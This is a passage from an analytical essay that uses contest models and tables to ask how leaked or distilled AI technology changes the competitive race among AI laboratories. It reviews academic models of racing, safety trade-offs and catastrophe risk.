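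The right unit cost to use in the contest model depends on the prize. If the prize goes to the first developer to reach a new capability, copying helps little, because there is nothing to copy until someone has succeeded. If the prize is business from customers who are content with older capabilities, the lower unit cost of copying applies, and a follower may be a strong contestant. According to Mozilla, the best open model was three index points behind the closed leader at 60 per cent of the price. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

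### Whether a leak can create a near-peer

A leak is most likely to create a near-peer when the recipient already has plenty of computing power. Suppose computing adds 1 to D's unit cost instead of 1.5, because D owns large data centres or has cheap electricity. D's unit cost before any leak is then 2, which is at the cutoff, so D stays out. The combination of distillation and leaked methods in the table would lower D's unit cost to 1.2, making D slightly stronger than B.

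Amazon's case suggests that computing power alone is not enough. Amazon is one of the world's largest operators of data centres, yet its Ergo model, which led American open-weight models in December 2026, was 175 days behind the leading closed models when Amazon released its weights. Such a company presumably lacks something other than chips, and leaked methods might supply it. But Amazon may have had better models that it did not release.

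Stolen weights might also create a near-peer by speeding up the recipient's own research. Supporters of racing often argue that AI systems may increasingly contribute to AI development, so that each advance makes the next one easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe and then question this argument in *Against racing to AGI*. If the argument is right, a stolen model would make further progress easier as well as supplying today's capability, and the distinction between the two would matter much less.

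But the laboratory that built the model would have the same assistant, and would have had it first. Both would need chips to run it, so whoever had more chips could run more copies and more experiments. In the cost table, AI assistance moves spending from staff to computing. This shift favours a recipient with few researchers and many chips, and does little for one already short of chips.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that a shortage of computing power holds some followers back. According to Lawfare, the company delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, then went back to chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. A Chinese technology blogger said V4 was limited to text because DeepSeek was short of computing power and cash. In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. On 16 November 2026 the US government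 said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

Money also limits how much a leak strengthens a developer, since a leak brings no customers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that the long-run position of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Closed laboratories earn revenue that pays for further research, and they may be able to train models directly on feedback from their users. A developer that copies a model benefits from past feedback but still lacks the users who would supply more.

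The best evidence on the other side is that the gap has stayed small. In a passage quoted by 4o4-ai, Lambert finds it surprising that the leaders' advantage in computing power has not widened their lead. He also considers closed models more robust and generally more useful than open models with similar scores, so the leaders may be further ahead in ways the tests do not measure. Even so, their extra computing power has given them less of an advantage than the cost table would suggest.

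On balance, most recipients are best described as mid-tier. They are close enough to the leaders to compete, but they depend on chips they struggle to get and on work the leaders do first. A near-peer would need abundant computing power and skilled staff of its own, and the ability to update its methods without another leak.

Anthropic's safeguards may help to show how much the followers depend on leakage. If distillation is the main reason they keep up, their lag should widen once the safeguards block most of the data they used to collect. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 for its predecessor, Kimi K3, so the lag had not widened by early November. But Moonshot AI may have gathered its training data before the safeguards took effect, so models trained entirely afterwards will be a better test.

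## What a mid-tier AI developer adds to the race

In the running example, a mid-tier entrant with a unit cost of 1.5 raises total effective effort by 9 per cent, and a near-peer with a unit cost of 1 raises it by 23 per cent. If A, B and C are AI laboratories and effective effort is research progress, the 9 per cent figure fits most recipients of leaked technology. Both figures are illustrations, not estimates.

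### Five mid-tier entrants for one near-peer

A leak can reach many developers at once, for example when a laboratory publishes a model's weights. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, though it still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. In the next table, developers with a unit cost of 1.5 join A, B and C one at a time.

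| Mid-tier entrants | Total effective effort | Added by the latest one | Each entrant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | | |
| 1 | 54.5 | 4.5 | 18.2% |
| 2 | 57.1 | 2.6 | 14.3% |
| 3 | 59.3 | 2.1 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 60.6 | 1.3 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 61.5 | 0.9 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 63.8 | 0.3 | 4.3% |

Five mid-tier entrants have the same effect on A, B and C as one near-peer. The five together have a 38.5 per cent chance of winning, the same as the near-peer, and C drops out in both cases. A and B make the same effort in both cases because they respond only to total effort. Total spending is 76.9 with the five and 65.1 with the near-peer, because each unit of progress costs the five 1.5 instead of 1.

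No number of mid-tier entrants can lift the total above V/1.5, or 66.7, whereas two near-peers would take it to 70.6.

A mid-tier entrant also adds less to a race that is already strong. If a near-peer has joined before D, D raises the total only from 61.5 to 63.2. If D faces only three laboratories, each as strong as A, the participation cutoff is exactly 1.5, so D stays out. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are about equally strong, a developer whose progress costs 50% more than theirs may therefore add nothing.

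These figures are for a lottery contest with a fixed set of rivals. In an all-pay auction, mid-tier entrants would add nothing to total effort, however many joined, because B would still outbid them all. If weak developers can enter and leave freely, the new ones may just replace others like them.

### Strengthening a laggard already in the race

A leak may help C instead of bringing in D. If C's unit cost falls from 1.75 to 1.5, total effective effort rises to 53.3, slightly less than the 54.5 that results when D enters at 1.5. C was already producing 6.25 units, so the leak adds only 4.4 units to its effort. But the other laboratories offset less of this gain than they do when D enters, with A and B together cutting their effort by 1.1 units.

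If C's unit cost falls to 1, the total is 61.5, the same as when a near-peer enters. The near-peer drives C out, so in both cases the race has two developers with a unit cost of 1 and B at 1.25. D does not drive C out when its unit cost is 1.5, so a mid-tier newcomer adds more than a mid-tier upgrade.

Published technology could do both. If C and D each end up with a unit cost of 1.5, the total is 57.1.

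Helping B would add as much progress as helping C. Cutting B's unit cost by 0.25 also brings total progress to 53.3, because the total depends only on the sum of the unit costs as long as no developer drops out. But total spending rises from 59.4 to 63.1 if C improves, which makes the race more even, and falls to 56 if B improves, which leaves C further behind.

### When a leak makes winning worth less

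So far the prize has stayed at 100. But a laboratory may earn less from developing a new capability if rivals can soon copy it and sell it cheaply.

Total effective effort is proportional to the prize. With D in the race at 1.5, it is 54.5 per cent of the prize, so it returns to 50 if the prize falls from 100 to 91.7. A fall of 8.3 per cent therefore cancels the mid-tier entrant's effect. Cancelling a near-peer's effect takes a fall of 18.75 per cent, while cancelling the effect of upgrading C to 1.5 takes only 6.25 per cent.

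Suppose the prize is a year of sales before rivals offer something as good, with the same profit each month. A leak that let rivals catch up one month earlier would then cut the prize by one twelfth, or 8.3 per cent, which is enough to cancel what D adds.

At that point the total is the same as before the leak, but A produces 22.7 units instead of 25, B produces 15.9 instead of 18.75, C produces 2.3 instead of 6.25, and D makes up the difference.

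The prize could also grow if a government sees a foreign rival approaching and rewards its own laboratories more for staying ahead. A prize 10 per cent larger would add slightly more to total effort than D's arrival does. With thresholds this low, it is hard to say with confidence even whether a mid-tier entrant raises or lowers total effort.

### More rivals in models of the AI race

Researchers have also modelled the AI race directly, usually to study how competition affects danger. An early example is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which teams of differing skill may skimp on safety to finish first. Extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. Surprisingly, better information can also make a disaster more likely.

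More recent contest models mostly vary the number of rivals, not their strength. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies identical laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI models more capable. Moving faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every laboratory's prospects. The race starts with an AI model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

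| Laboratories | Computing power devoted to capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The row for three laboratories is an input to the model. Gan took the length and risk in that row from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that three laboratories would devote 50 per cent of their computing power to research. The model then produces the other rows. With four laboratories, research takes all the computing power except the 5 per cent that Gan sets aside for safety.

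In Gan's main model, each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows, whereas in the lottery contest a third equal rival makes the other two reduce their effort. Much of the difference comes from the model's assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many laboratories there are. Each laboratory therefore creates half the danger when there are two but only a quarter when there are four, which gives it less reason to slow down.

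Gan measures eagerness to race by how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a laboratory would accept it. The figure is 5.0 per cent with two laboratories, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. If each laboratory instead creates a fixed amount of danger, Gan's formula gives 7.5, 8.3 and 8.0 per cent, so a fourth laboratory makes the others slightly less eager. In Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, total danger still rises with each new laboratory.

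The assumption also affects what the model implies about weak rivals. If one of three laboratories almost stops, the other two devote 35 per cent of their computing power to research, compared with 11 per cent when there are only two laboratories. The slow laboratory has almost no chance of winning, but the other two race harder because each still counts only a third of the danger instead of half. The result is therefore poor evidence that a weak rival speeds up the leaders.

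*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Beyond a critical market size, firms in the model race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

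A leak does not fit this model neatly because D brings its own chips and staff, so it enlarges the industry's total resources as well as dividing them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do vary each firm's resources. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, because firms can put more into both speed and safety.

### Paying with money and paying with risk

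AI race models and the lottery contest can also disagree about how incumbents respond for a more basic reason. In the lottery contest, effort costs money, whereas in the AI models the main downside of speed is a higher chance of losing everything, which matters less to a developer with less to lose. A developer's effort therefore depends on the percentage by which extra effort raises its expected payoff, rather than the absolute amount.

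In the earlier raffle, suppose a player holds 30 of the 100 tickets and the others then buy 10 more. Another ticket is now worth less money to that player. But it raises the player's chance of winning by slightly more in relative terms, 2.40% instead of 2.31%, so it is worth a slightly bigger risk of losing everything.

An incumbent like B might respond to a new rival by cutting its research budget and taking more risks at the same time.

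*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes the same property. In its model, two firms with identical profit functions advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. Further progress raises a firm's profits by at least as large a percentage when its rival is more advanced. A later version of the paper justifies the permanent stop by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure.

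If the firms can see each other stop, the more advanced one stops somewhere between two limits. The lower limit is where it would stop if its rival had made no progress, and the upper limit is where it would stop if its rival were fixed level with it. A close rival can therefore push the leader further than a distant one. But if a rival's progress reduces profits by a fixed percentage, the limits coincide and closeness makes no difference. A closer rival pushes the leader further only if it makes progress more rewarding, and the model doesn't establish whether that happens in the AI industry.

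In this model only the leader's level of technology creates risk, so a follower can add to total effort without adding to the danger. It adds to the danger only by overtaking the leader or pushing it to advance further.

In Gan's model, laboratories have no reason to race if they all publish their findings immediately, because none can get ahead. Each laboratory also takes account of all the danger its research adds. The three laboratories then devote 0.06 per cent of their computing power to capability research, the same share as if they had jointly chosen a common pace.

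Leakage falls far short of that. The leader keeps its head start until its work leaks, and the recipient need not share anything in return. Gan notes that a delay in publication is enough to restore part of the contest.

Partial sharing may even make matters worse. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to deploy AI too early when their technologies are more closely correlated, and copying a leader makes a developer's technology more like the leader's. They also find an opposing effect, in which firms may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments for free.

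### When followers give up

In the running example, each developer chooses its effort once. In a longer race, developers can see who is ahead, and a developer may be behind without being weak.

To see how a head start changes the lottery contest, suppose two developers with unit costs of 1 compete for a prize of 100, and the leader already has some progress that counts towards winning.

| Leader's head start | Leader's new effort | Follower's new effort | Total new effort |
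|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leader eases off straight away, because its head start replaces work it would otherwise do. The follower keeps up its effort until the lead is large, then does less, and eventually gives up. In a race with several rounds, the follower might give up sooner, since a leader that sees a rival approaching can speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh trace the idea that followers get discouraged to patent-race models of the 1980s, in which firms watch and respond to each other's progress.

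A leak can therefore add more effort in a race over time than in the running example. If it cuts a lead of 100 to 25, the follower resumes work and total new effort rises from 0 to 25. If it removes the lead, both developers work and the total rises to 50.

But copied progress can also replace new work. Suppose that D, with a unit cost of 1.5, joins A, B and C and starts with 5 units copied from a leader. D then produces 4.9 units instead of 9.9, and the total stays at 54.5. Only 49.5 of those units are new, slightly fewer than the three incumbents would have produced without D.

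A lead may also become too large for any leak to close. RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI leads to wider use and wider use pays for still better AI, until followers can no longer catch up.

For the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) assumes that news of a competitor's progress encourages a laboratory to speed up if it could still catch up, and discourages it if the lead is insurmountable. Ding gives an example of the first response. OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

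#### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they are ahead or behind in a race. The analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a participant chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the participant's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

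The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The data supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han made before the experiment: that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk would help explain their choices.

The results on falling behind come from a later, exploratory analysis. Participants' odds of choosing unsafe development were 80 to 90 per cent higher if their opponent had just done so. When both had just played safely, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This second result is fragile, since it is narrowly statistically significant when the analysis accounts for each participant's first choice and not significant otherwise. When a participant had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that a lead slightly raised the odds of another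 unsafe choice.

The experiment somewhat supports the idea that a follower takes more risks to catch up. It cannot show whether a weak developer would give up, because the participants were equally strong and both choices moved them forward. The experimenters also did not randomly assign who fell behind. This depended partly on participants' own earlier choices, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

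### When leaders react before anyone catches up

A leading laboratory may expect a leak and build more data centres before the recipient is ready to compete. Suppose A commits to its effort first, and the others see it before choosing theirs. The next table compares total effort in this case with total effort when everyone chooses at the same time.

| Potential entrant | Total if all choose at once | Total if A commits first |
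|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 57.1 |
| D with a unit cost of 1.5 | 54.5 | 66.7 |
| D with a unit cost of 1 | 61.5 | 72.2 |

Without D, A does best by producing 40.8 units, just enough to keep C out. If D can enter with a unit cost of 1.5, A produces 55.6 units to keep out both C and D. Total effort rises by 9.5 even though D never competes, and this increase is more than twice what D adds when everyone chooses at once. If D is instead a near-peer, A cannot profitably keep it out, so A commits to only 45.1 units and lets D compete.

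A mid-tier developer may therefore have its largest effect as a threat. This requires A to know roughly how strong D will be, and A's rivals to believe that A will not cut back later.

AI companies seem to have reasons to commit early. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that compete for a few dominant positions and may rush to invest early for a head start. It estimates that the race has pushed investment about 50 per cent above the level best for society. The rush also makes a bust more likely, and a bust would leave less money for later research.

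Leaders can also respond by disclosing less. In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability can warn the public, but a rival can read the warning as a sign of progress. Laboratories with a valuable lead have more to lose from a rival's pursuit, so they keep quiet more often. In one numerical example, they publish 18 per cent of their verified findings of danger, while less advanced laboratories publish 28 per cent. Ding places *The simple game theory of AI race* (2026), by Biais, Landier and Vives, among the models in which rivals' risk-taking depends on what they can observe about each other.

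A leader also doesn't always speed up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, and one can be ahead of the other. Danger grows with the leader's distance above a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. When the danger is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the follower always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance and then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. If the follower draws level before the technology has gone too far beyond the threshold, both firms pause.

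A leak that narrows the gap would shorten the leader's pause but might not restart the race. But this follower, though behind, is as strong as the leader, because both firms have the same top speed and earn profits in the same way. A mid-tier developer with a lower top speed would take longer to catch a leader that had paused, and would never catch one that kept racing.

Restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their progress. If a new capability becomes visible only after a delay, a developer can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking the equilibrium is more tempting.

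### When followers want a different prize

In all of these models, developers compete for the same thing, but a recipient of leaked technology may not be trying to overtake the leaders. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, argues that there are two races. Being first is what counts for the United States and China, while other countries can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without developing their own frontier models.

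If D only wants to sell or use AI of that kind, it does not enter the race between A, B and C, and their total effective effort stays at 50. That total falls to 45 if D's cheaper products take away a tenth of the prize the leaders hope to win.
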